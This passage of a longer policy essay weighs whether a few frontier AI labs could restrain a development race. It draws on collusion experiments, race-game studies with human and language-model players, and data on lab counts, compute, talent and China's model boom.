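A small group can therefore agree easily and still achieve little. It may include only some of the labs that create the danger. Three American labs could keep a pact while four others carried on. Its members may also agree only to what they can enforce. Stigler expected firms that detect cheating slowly to set prices barely above the competitive level, where cheating gains them little. Labs that can't see each other's research could likewise agree to go only slightly slower than they would have anyway, a promise they would all keep but that would hardly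 reduce the risk.

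## Laboratory experiments on group size, collusion and racing

Oligopoly theory gives the conditions under which a group can restrain itself, but people may fail to do so even when they could. Economists have tested this on volunteers since at least the early 1960s. In a typical market experiment, each participant runs a firm on a computer, chooses a price or a quantity in every round, and earns money based on the firm's profits. Most of these experiments concern prices and sales, but two from 2026 concern a race to build a risky technology.

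### Where theory draws the line

Much of this work started from a theoretical claim that "four are few and six are many". It comes from a 1973 model by the economist Reinhard Selten, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on game theory. Firms in the model could sign binding cartel contracts, so the open question was which of them would join.

A simplified version of Selten's model shows why a stable cartel of all firms can have at most four members. Suppose identical firms choose quantities, demand is linear, and the cartel commits to its output before any outsider does. A cartel of all the firms earns the monopoly profit, say 100, and splits it equally. If one firm leaves, the others do best by together producing as much as a monopolist would. The firm that left adds its own output, which halves the profit margin, and earns 25. A member of a four-firm cartel already gets 25 and has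 no reason to leave, but a member of a five-firm cartel gets only 20, so it leaves. In Selten's richer model, five firms is the borderline case.

Participants in most market experiments have no such contracts, so any collusion among them is tacit.

### Markets with two to five sellers

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) answered Selten in the title of their paper, *Two are Few and Four are Many*. They reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones in which two, three, four or five firms chose quantities under a single design. In the simplest market of this kind, a cartel sells half as much as firms would if competition drove the price down to cost. In the Nash equilibrium, where each firm maximizes its own profit given what the others produce, total sales rise from two thirds of the competitive amount with two firms to three quarters with three and five sixths with five.

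Pairs of firms produced somewhat less than the Nash equilibrium amount, while groups of three tended to produce that amount. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced nearly the competitive amount. Larger groups therefore produced more, both because the Nash amount rises with the number of firms and because participants stopped staying below it.

Firms may produce more than the Nash amount because they imitate each other. If every unit sells for 10 more than it costs, a firm that sells 30 units earns 300 and a firm that sells 20 earns 200. A firm that copies the most profitable one will therefore produce more, even though all the firms earn less when everyone does this. A lab that copies what the market leader did last quarter could make the same mistake.

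More time to learn restraint may not be enough for four firms to collude. Earlier experimenters had found that very competitive markets slowly became collusive over 1,200 periods of play. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated this and got the same result for two firms. But none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets stayed above the Nash amount throughout.

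Earlier studies had not been able to confirm that four firms collude less than three. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the existing experiments in a meta-analysis and added two of their own, with 368 participants. Collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. The second drop appeared both when the firms were alike and when they differed. This matters because a merger changes both the number of firms and their relative sizes, and theory predicts that unequal firms collude less.

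It is less settled why group size has this effect. An extra firm usually strengthens the incentive to cheat, but people in a larger group may also be less willing to risk cooperating, even when cooperation remains an equilibrium. To separate these explanations, Martinez Martinez and Normann vary the number of players in a prisoner's dilemma while holding constant how hard cooperation is to sustain. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* concludes that small groups collude more because of their incentives, or because the collusive choice is easier to spot, and not because of group size itself. If so, labs could get some of the benefit of a smaller field by changing the rewards for hurrying, without merging.

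The same paper also reviews a 2018 experiment by Fonseca and colleagues with up to six firms, about the number Hassabis counts at the AI frontier. Output became more collusive when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again from four to two. Going from six firms to four may therefore make a market less fiercely competitive, but the results of Huck and colleagues suggest it would still not produce restraint.

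### When sellers may talk

In the experiments described so far, participants could not talk to each other. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared price-setting markets of various sizes with and without communication. Talking raised profits at every group size, most of all in medium-sized groups. This is probably because two firms can collude fairly well without talking, while large groups have trouble keeping to their agreements.

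Communication therefore narrows the gap in collusion between two firms and a handful. The heads of the leading AI labs know each other and have discussed a pause on the same stage, so experiments that allow communication are the better comparison for them. The advantage of having two or three labs instead of six is probably smaller than experiments without communication suggest.

### A model of careful and careless teams

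The race experiments of 2026 grew out of *To regulate or not*, a 2019 model by The Anh Han and colleagues. The model uses evolutionary game theory to simulate a population of 100 teams that race in groups. Some teams always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Instead of calculating the best strategy, teams that earn less tend to adopt the strategies of those that earn more.

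An unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but it runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. When the final prize is close and far outweighs everything else, the model's prediction depends on p and the number of teams.

Suppose two teams compete for a prize worth 1. An unsafe team finishes in two thirds of the time a safe team takes, so the prize is worth 1.5 to it per unit of time. Before allowing for setbacks, it wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against another unsafe one, a total of 2.25. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, a total of 0.5. If p is the chance that an unsafe team loses the prize to a setback, imitation favours safety only if 0.5 is more than 2.25 × (1 − p), so p must exceed 0.78. Yet the teams would be better off if all of them were safe as soon as p exceeds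 0.33. Han and colleagues call the range between these two values the dilemma zone, where safety is better for everyone but the population drifts towards unsafe development.

The supplement to the paper extends the formula to any number of teams.

| Teams | Risk above which all would do better if all were safe | Risk above which imitation favours safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
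| 4 | 33% | 92% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |

More teams widen the dilemma zone because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team. Going from two teams to three widens it the most. Conditional safety doesn't help here because a team that starts safely has lost the race by the time it reacts.

If the prize is remote, teams earn most of their income from a market of fixed size, and extra teams do harm in a different way, by shrinking the share from which each must pay for its own precautions. If the market is worth 6 per round and precautions cost each team 1, two teams earn 3 each and spend a third of it on safety, while five earn 1.2 each and spend nearly all of it. Universal safety then benefits the group only if the risk of a setback is above 33 percent with two teams and above 83 percent with five.

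### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of this race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played once against another participant, with both acting as technology companies.

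In every round, each player chose to develop safely, which moved their company one step, or unsafely, which moved it 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

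Suppose the only strategies are to be always safe or always unsafe, and c is the cap.

- Two safe players expect 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 each.
- An unsafe player against a safe one expects 121.6 × (1 − c), so safety on both sides is an equilibrium only if c is at least 0.515.
- Two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − c) each. A player who switched to safety would lose the race and earn 5.4, so unsafe play on both sides is an equilibrium as long as c is at most 0.921.

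| Cap on the risk | Points each, both safe | Points each, both unsafe | Equilibrium | Unsafe choices from round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | Both unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | Either | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | Either | 56% |

Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at a cap of 90 percent than at 60, but participants did not. Their taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their play. At the 90 percent cap, people chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though two players who always did so could expect about 14 pence each, compared with £1.18 each for two who always chose safe development.

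Both caps lie between the two thresholds, which might explain why behaviour was the same. But the thresholds don't account for players reacting to each other. Against a rival who always chooses safe development, a player can choose unsafe development once, win by half a step, and run hardly any risk. Once the model allows such strategies, always choosing safe development is not an equilibrium at any of the three caps. At the 90 percent cap, the only equilibrium is to start safely and then copy the rival. That strategy leaves a player half a step behind an unsafe rival, which is a safe position in this game.

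The 10 percent group did play unsafely more often. But Domingos and Han added that group months later, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant in analyses that adjusted for nationality, age and sex.

### Ahead, level and behind

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in a version of the analysis that leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just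 been unsafe themselves, a lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Overall, winners were unsafe more often than losers, as expected when unsafe development is faster.

All players were level in the first round. Those who chose unsafe development in that round tended to choose it more often later, though the evidence for this is weak.

The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. After one player made an unsafe move, the odds that the other would do so in the next round were about 80 percent higher. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others, and adjusting for this reduced the increase to about 33 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

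These results fit the theory that close rivals provoke each other better than they fit the simplest patent-race models, in which a laggard gives up. Because every participant had exactly one rival, and no group played alone or against three others, the experiment can't test whether rivalry itself makes people reckless or whether fewer contenders race less.

### Language models as companies

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Han and Domingos, had language models play the same game and extended it to five companies. In races between two companies, the average share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share was 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 56 percent for the human participants.

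For the larger races, the researchers used two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself. They ran 180 races, ten for each combination of model, risk cap and number of companies.

| | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies were added. The researchers don't claim that the number of companies had an effect, and the design wouldn't support that claim, because adding companies also changes the payoffs and lengthens the instructions. The companies share a market of fixed size, so if all of them are safe, each earns 1 point per round with two companies and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five.

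The most important comparison, between two and three companies under matching conditions, is missing. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 50 to 58 percent of the time in separate two-company races and 84 percent of the time with three companies. Han's model predicts the largest jump between two and three companies, but the two sets of races used different conditions, so the gap may have other causes. GPT-5-nano showed almost no gap.

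The wording of the instructions made much more difference than the number of rivals. Describing a company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing the number of companies moved it by 11 points at most. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of those asking for the state of the race after a move. Pham and colleagues did not run that test on the two models in the larger races, so it is unclear whether those models were following the game.

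### From volunteers to firms

The market experiments are the better evidence on the effect of group size. Many teams have run them over several decades, with broadly similar results. *Tacit Collusion*, a meta-study of these experiments, found little sign of publication bias, but it also warns that a laboratory market is only analogous to a real one.

Professional experience may affect the results. In a 2014 experiment by Waichman and colleagues, two firms colluded more often than three when they could not communicate, but the effect was not statistically significant among participants who were managers. Managers may behave differently, or the sample may have been too small to show the effect. The stakes may matter too, because a £2 prize is enough to make people think about their choice, but nobody's career or company depends on it. A lab's decision also passes through a board, investors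 and lawyers, who may slow a reckless founder or push a cautious one to hurry.

Language models are weaker stand-ins for companies than human volunteers are, because changing a few words in the instructions can make a simulated company reckless instead of cautious. They are cheap to run, though, so they are useful for finding experimental designs worth trying with people.

These experiments differ most from the AI race in what happens when something goes wrong. In the market games, restraint costs customers money and the firms face no disaster. In Domingos and Han's race, a setback hurts only the winner, so falling behind protects a player. An AI catastrophe could ruin everyone, and in Gan's model this shared harm is part of the reason an extra rival makes each lab less careful. Testing this would require a race in which one player's setback wipes out everyone's earnings, run with groups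 of two, three and six.

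## Whether scarce researchers limit entry to the frontier

Nobody sets the number of AI labs the way an experimenter sets the number of sellers in a market. The argument for a small field depends on the number staying low because only a few labs can find enough elite researchers. To test that, it helps to know how many labs compete at the frontier now, which depends on how far behind the leaders a lab can be and still count.

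### Three labs or nine

The table uses Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score, 159.4. At Epoch's trend rate of 14 points a year, a three-month lag corresponds to 3.5 points.

| Months behind the best model | Lowest score that qualifies | Labs that qualify, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 155.9 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
| 6 | 152.4 | The same three and Meta |
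| 12 | 145.4 | The same four, xAI, and the Chinese labs Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek |

The margins of error are wide. GPT-5.5 Pro's score could plausibly be as low as 155.8, and that of Meta's Muse Spark as high as 163.7, so Meta may belong in the top row.

Two months later the field looked more crowded. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the number of labs with a model above 50 on its index rose from two in early June to six by 17 July. Anthropic had 60 points, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it) 54, and Z.ai and Meta 51 each. According to yaroslavvb's calculation from the same index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), OpenAI had reached 51 in early March. A lab above 50 in mid-July was therefore at most about four and a half months behind OpenAI.

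Google was not among the six. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked it seventh among labs, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai as well as the two leaders. On 28 October Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now ranked first. A count on a single date can miss a strong lab that is between releases.

Comparing scores from different months is also risky, because the tests change. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 points in July and 50 in September, after Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of its index.

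The choice of test also affects which labs appear to lead. In late November 2026, the top 15 entries in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, came from Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google. OpenAI had none of them, although it ranked second on Artificial Analysis' broader index that month.

### What a talent cap predicts

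If scarce researchers limited the number of labs, the record of entry should have some recognisable features.

- New contenders would come only from insiders who leave an existing lab, or from companies that hire insiders away.
- The number of contenders would stay flat even as investment rose.
- Results would follow people, so a lab that hired stars would soon improve.

The number of labs at the frontier has varied. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for most of a year, and one or two labs at a time held the frontier on Artificial Analysis' index for most of the period since late 2022. In its review of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported more intense competition and no consolidation.

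The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. By March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other, and DeepSeek, in sixth place, was 79 points behind Anthropic. On the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61 percent of the time.

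Investment grew much faster than the number of labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A strict cap set by scarce researchers can't explain why the number of labs rose with spending, but a looser cap can, since the pool of capable people has probably grown as well. If the Brookings technologist's guess of about 100 such people were still right, nine labs would average 11 each, so either the pool is now much larger or a lab needs only about a dozen.

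Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 percent since the 2010s. Yet during those years xAI entered the frontier and Meta returned to it. This is weak evidence against the claim that scarce researchers cap the number of frontier labs, because the figure counts all AI researchers and developers, and a frontier lab may need only a few exceptional ones.

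Every contender outside China fits the prediction about insiders. That doesn't prove much either, since founders in most industries learned the trade at an existing firm, and investors like teams with a track record. Better evidence comes from companies that had famous researchers but less money, and from companies that had plenty of money but had fallen behind.

### Teams that left to start their own lab

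Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Three years later, its Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic is the best example of a spin-out that reached the frontier, and it did so while entry was still fairly cheap. According to Epoch's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure.

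Mistral had a similar start. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023. But Mistral Large 4 scored only 26 on Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon had about 60. Raschka (2026) breaks Mistral's score down into 41 out of 100 for knowledge work, 19 for coding and 13 for science.

Thinking Machines had even better-known founders. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started it in 2025 with several former colleagues. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, its best models scored 25 and 26 on the index in October 2026, against 54 to 58 for the top five entries. One of the top open-weight models, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46, so Thinking Machines could have scored higher by adapting a model that anyone can download. Its low scores therefore probably reflect what the team could train with its own resources.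 In November it released Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on a newer version of the index but does well for its size.

The company may still catch up, since it is less than two years old and Anthropic took three years to reach first place. But FutureSearch pushed back its forecasts for new labs after considering how hard it is to catch up with well-funded incumbents. It thinks another newcomer, Discovery Loop, is very unlikely to have a frontier model for many years and may never have one.

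Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge because it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so public tests can't show whether its researchers were enough to reach the frontier. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded the lab in 2024. Meta hired away another co-founder, Daniel Gross, in 2025.

These cases suggest that elite researchers are not enough to reach the frontier. If talent were the only thing in short supply, Mistral and Thinking Machines should be much closer to it.

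### Companies that already had money

xAI began in the same year as Mistral, and recruited from some of the same places. Elon Musk staffed it with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch's index, level with the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier. So xAI caught up in about two years, while Mistral did not.

Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took seven to eight times as much computation as training GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later and which scored 2.6 points higher. Epoch calls both estimates speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI used more chips to partly make up for having less know-how than OpenAI.

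Meta is the best evidence that talent matters. It had money and chips, but its Llama 4 models of 2025 disappointed. That summer it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, and offered very high pay to researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals. Its first Muse Spark model came out in April 2026, three to four months behind the best model on Epoch's index. By September Meta ranked third among labs on Artificial Analysis' index. By November its Muse Wonder Full was rated 1857 on GDPval-AA, against 1866 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The margin of error is about 25 points either way, so the two models were practically tied.

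Meta recovered within a year of the hiring, which makes it harder to believe Altman's claim that many thousands of people could probably do the work. But Meta also reorganised its AI work, so new management may explain part of the improvement. Moonshot and Z.ai passed 50 on Artificial Analysis' index in the same six weeks as Meta, which suggests that something else helped all three, such as techniques that had become widely known.

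### Chips and capital

Epoch has estimated the computing power that five American developers used at the end of 2025. It converts all chips to a common unit, the H100, which is a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The table shows these estimates alongside the scores from July 2026.

| Lab | Computing power, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Artificial Analysis score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 59 |
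| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 50 or below |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 60 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 51 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 54 |

Among these five, labs with more chips did not reliably score higher. SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's computing power and scored only five points lower. Google had about two and a half times as much as SpaceXAI but scored below it. The estimate for Google is the least certain, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Epoch has to guess how much of the parent company's capacity goes to DeepMind.

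Staff numbers don't explain the order either. Epoch AI (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of employees but were still well behind Google DeepMind.

Chips seem to matter more for getting into the group than for rank within it. The table includes every lab outside China that passed 50 in July, as well as Google, which took first place in October. It doesn't include Mistral or Thinking Machines. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a lab with a good model can raise money for chips more easily. That may well have happened at Anthropic, but Meta had its chips before it had a competitive model.

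A newcomer also needs far more computing power than newcomers once did. SpaceXAI, in fifth place, had about six times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as OpenAI had two years earlier. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

Compute accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even very expensive researchers cost less. Hiring all 100 of the people in the Brookings guess for $100 million each, the size of the signing bonuses that Altman said Meta was offering in 2025, would cost $10 billion. That is about as much as Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. But this comparison understates how scarce the best researchers are if they won't leave their lab at any price.

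There seem to be enough chips for a new lab to use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five labs in the table together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. A new lab could also rent instead of building data centres, but it would need investors willing to pay billions of dollars in rent before it had a product to sell. Entry may get harder, because the leading labs' share of the world's computing power could grow a lot.

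SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. It would presumably have kept those chips if its researchers could have made better use of them. This suggests SpaceXAI is short of something other than chips, which could be researchers or customers.

Capital appears to limit start-ups with famous founders, while large companies that already have chips are more likely to be short of people who know how to use them. The small number of contenders outside China is therefore due more to the price of computing power than to a fixed supply of experts, though the price would matter less if more people knew how to train a good model cheaply.

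This makes the size of the field less stable than a talent cap would. By Forethought's reasoning about revenue and training costs, rising revenue makes room for more labs, and a slump could remove some. Competition may cause a slump. In July, Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on Artificial Analysis' index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower and cost $1.04, and Grok 4.5 scored six points lower than Fable and cost $0.31. If customers accept a slightly weaker model for about a ninth of the price, the leading labs will find it harder to pay for their next models.

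### What a newcomer can copy

A lab needs far less of every resource to match last year's frontier, because others have already found out what works. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4, though Epoch estimates that it took less than a third of the computation to train. It also slightly outscored Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and, on Epoch's speculative estimate, took nearly a hundred times as much computation as Kimi K2.5.

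These figures understate the cost of following because they cover only training runs. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs. A follower can skip many of those experiments if it learns their results from papers, former employees of other labs, or the behaviour of a rival's product. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires access to the stronger model but not to the people who built it. A model trained only by imitation is unlikely to surpass the one it imitates, so distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead.

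Open-weight models help newcomers even more, because a company can start from a trained model without employing anyone who could have trained it. These models lag the best closed ones by four months, compared with the three months that Epoch AI estimated earlier.

The four-month lag may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. They trailed by an average of 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the trend rate. The lag measures how long ago another model reached the same score, so it can miss how far the leader has moved since. In the comparison by yaroslavvb, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached 51 points in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI did, but by then Claude Fable 5 was at 60. Open-weight models also trail further on some skills. In October 2026, the best of them was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities.

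Whether open-weight models create new contenders depends on the definition of a contender. If it means any company within six months of the frontier, one that adapts a strong open-weight model might qualify without having trained anything large. It would compete for customers, and perhaps be another source of accidents, but would do little to advance the frontier. To lead, a lab must discover things that nobody has published, and experienced researchers are hardest to replace in that work.

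Newcomers who rely on open-weight models also depend on the few companies that publish strong ones. If those companies stopped, newcomers would again have to train their own.

### When AI does the research

AI that can do research may eventually make scarce experts less important. Epoch has tracked how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code largely by themselves. That use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, has recently been doubling about every month.

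That measures how much the researchers use agents, not how much they get done. An agent costs as much to run overnight on a bad idea as on a good one. Much of the growth may also be in routine programming, which is not why elite researchers are scarce. To replace the people who lead training runs, agents would have to choose promising experiments and spot why a run is failing.

Even if agents get that good, they may not help newcomers much. The labs that build the best agents can use them before anyone else, and a start-up would have to buy access from a rival. Agents also need chips. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so running more agents would leave less for experiments, training runs and customers. A lab with plenty of chips but few experts, as SpaceXAI may be, could gain a great deal from agents. Thinking Machines, which has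 well-known researchers but weaker models, could gain less, because agents would do work its researchers can already do and increase its need for chips, which it seems to lack.

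## China's hundred models and what remained of them

Far more organisations have tried to build large models in China than in the United States, so a limit on the number of capable teams should be easier to see there. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Chinese companies, universities and institutes released so many language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) that people in the industry spoke of a "battle of a hundred models".

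### How many there were, and who paid

The name "hundred models" was about right by mid-2023. Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) cites a consultancy's count of some 130 models launched in China since 2019, 64 of them between January and July 2023. An institute under the science ministry counted at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters that year, 38 of them from Beijing, according to China Daily. That threshold was low, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. *Trends in China's LLMs* selected 26 important models from 2020 to 2022, based on their size and training compute. The official numbers kept growing, and China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) gives China about 40 percent of the world's total.

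Chinese model builders had several sources of funding. Alibaba, best known for e-commerce, invested billions in at least five leading start-ups while developing its own Qwen models, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Local authorities also supported model builders. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was spun out of Tsinghua University.

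### Filing with the regulator

Rules in force since August 2023 cover any chatbot or similar service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Covington's *A Practitioner's Guide to China's New Generative AI* (2023) explains that providers must carry out a security assessment and file the service before launch. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which had run a registry of recommendation algorithms since March 2022. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the procedures as poorly formalised and constantly changing.

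Providers work from a standard that names more than 30 risks. Some, such as biased output and leaks of personal information, are familiar everywhere, while others concern answers about China's political system and history, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard. The first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, and MERICS blames the state's requirements for the late start.

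The table gives the number of services that had completed national filing. The early figures come from MERICS and Cui (2025). The later ones come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), and a notice from the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

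| Date | Services filed |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 8 |
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| July 2025 | over 490 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

The total grew almost twentyfold in under three years, but the number of teams that could train a strong model did not. ABC Color notes that the figures do not match the number of models or firms. An app that only calls someone else's filed model registers with its local regulator instead of filing nationally. By the end of October 2026, 955 such apps had registered.

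### Who stopped and who stayed

Some start-ups gave up the most expensive work. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, founded 01.AI in 2023. In early 2025 01.AI said it would leave the largest models to companies that could afford them, and it set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Baichuan concentrated on medical models.

Other companies entered long after the first rush. Xiaomi, the phone and household device maker, released its first MiMo model in 2025. The food-delivery company Meituan followed in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0. Gul thinks dozens of Chinese companies are still building competitive models, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, StepFun and MiniMax. He relies partly on the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where Xiaomi soon had nearly a fifth of the traffic and LongCat reached the top three. Cheap models attract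 traffic even when they are well behind the best, so their popularity shows that many firms have a product customers want, but not that those firms are contenders.

The number of Chinese contenders depends on the month as well as the cutoff. In May 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek all trailed the best model by six to twelve months. By mid-July, Moonshot and Z.ai were within six months, and Moonshot was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Xiaomi's best model had scored 46 in October, which puts it in the same group as Moonshot's.

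Part of that fall occurred because Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware also reports an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from October, put the gap between the two countries' best models at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. That is hard to reconcile with 47 points against 65, though it may be based on another test or on results from the summer.

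At least five Chinese labs have come within about a year of the frontier, and two of them were within six months for a time. Anyone who argues that a shortage of elite researchers strictly limits how many labs can compete would have to explain where all of these labs found theirs.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. More than half of those with known affiliations had never had one outside China. Only 24 percent of the contributors had any ties to the United States, and 63 percent of that group had spent just one year there. A core team of 31 averaged over 1,500 citations each, which led Zegart and Johnston to reject the popular story that DeepSeek had succeeded with unknown beginners.

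Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, covers 356 authors of seven papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145, or 53.5 percent, have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. With the other 85 included, the share would be 41 percent if all of them had worked abroad and 65 percent if none had.

The core team looks different from the rest, since only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have purely Chinese careers. Up to two thirds of the core may therefore have studied or worked abroad. The 80 authors with an American affiliation are the most cited group, with 4,108 citations on average. Citations are a flawed measure here because DeepSeek's own success raised them. The median for the whole pool rose from 249 to 681 in a year.

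Foreign training probably helped DeepSeek, but the company didn't have to recruit from American labs to get it. Of the researchers who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China, and how long they had stayed in the United States didn't predict who would return. DeepSeek's core alone was a third as large as the hundred people in the Brookings guess. Not everyone who co-wrote seven papers could lead a training run, but the guess still looks too low, or at least seems to count too few people outside the United States.

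The flow of researchers between the two countries mostly favours the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research Qian cites in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She writes that Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Chinese labs still came within months of the frontier, but none has led it on the broad indices, so it is unclear whether they could do so with the same people.

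### Imitation and chips

Most of the hundred models were never near the frontier, so we can infer little about elite researchers from their number. In 2023, many teams could train a modest model from public papers, and others did not even need to train one. Covington noted that year that Chinese cloud providers already offered foreign open-source models for developers to build on.

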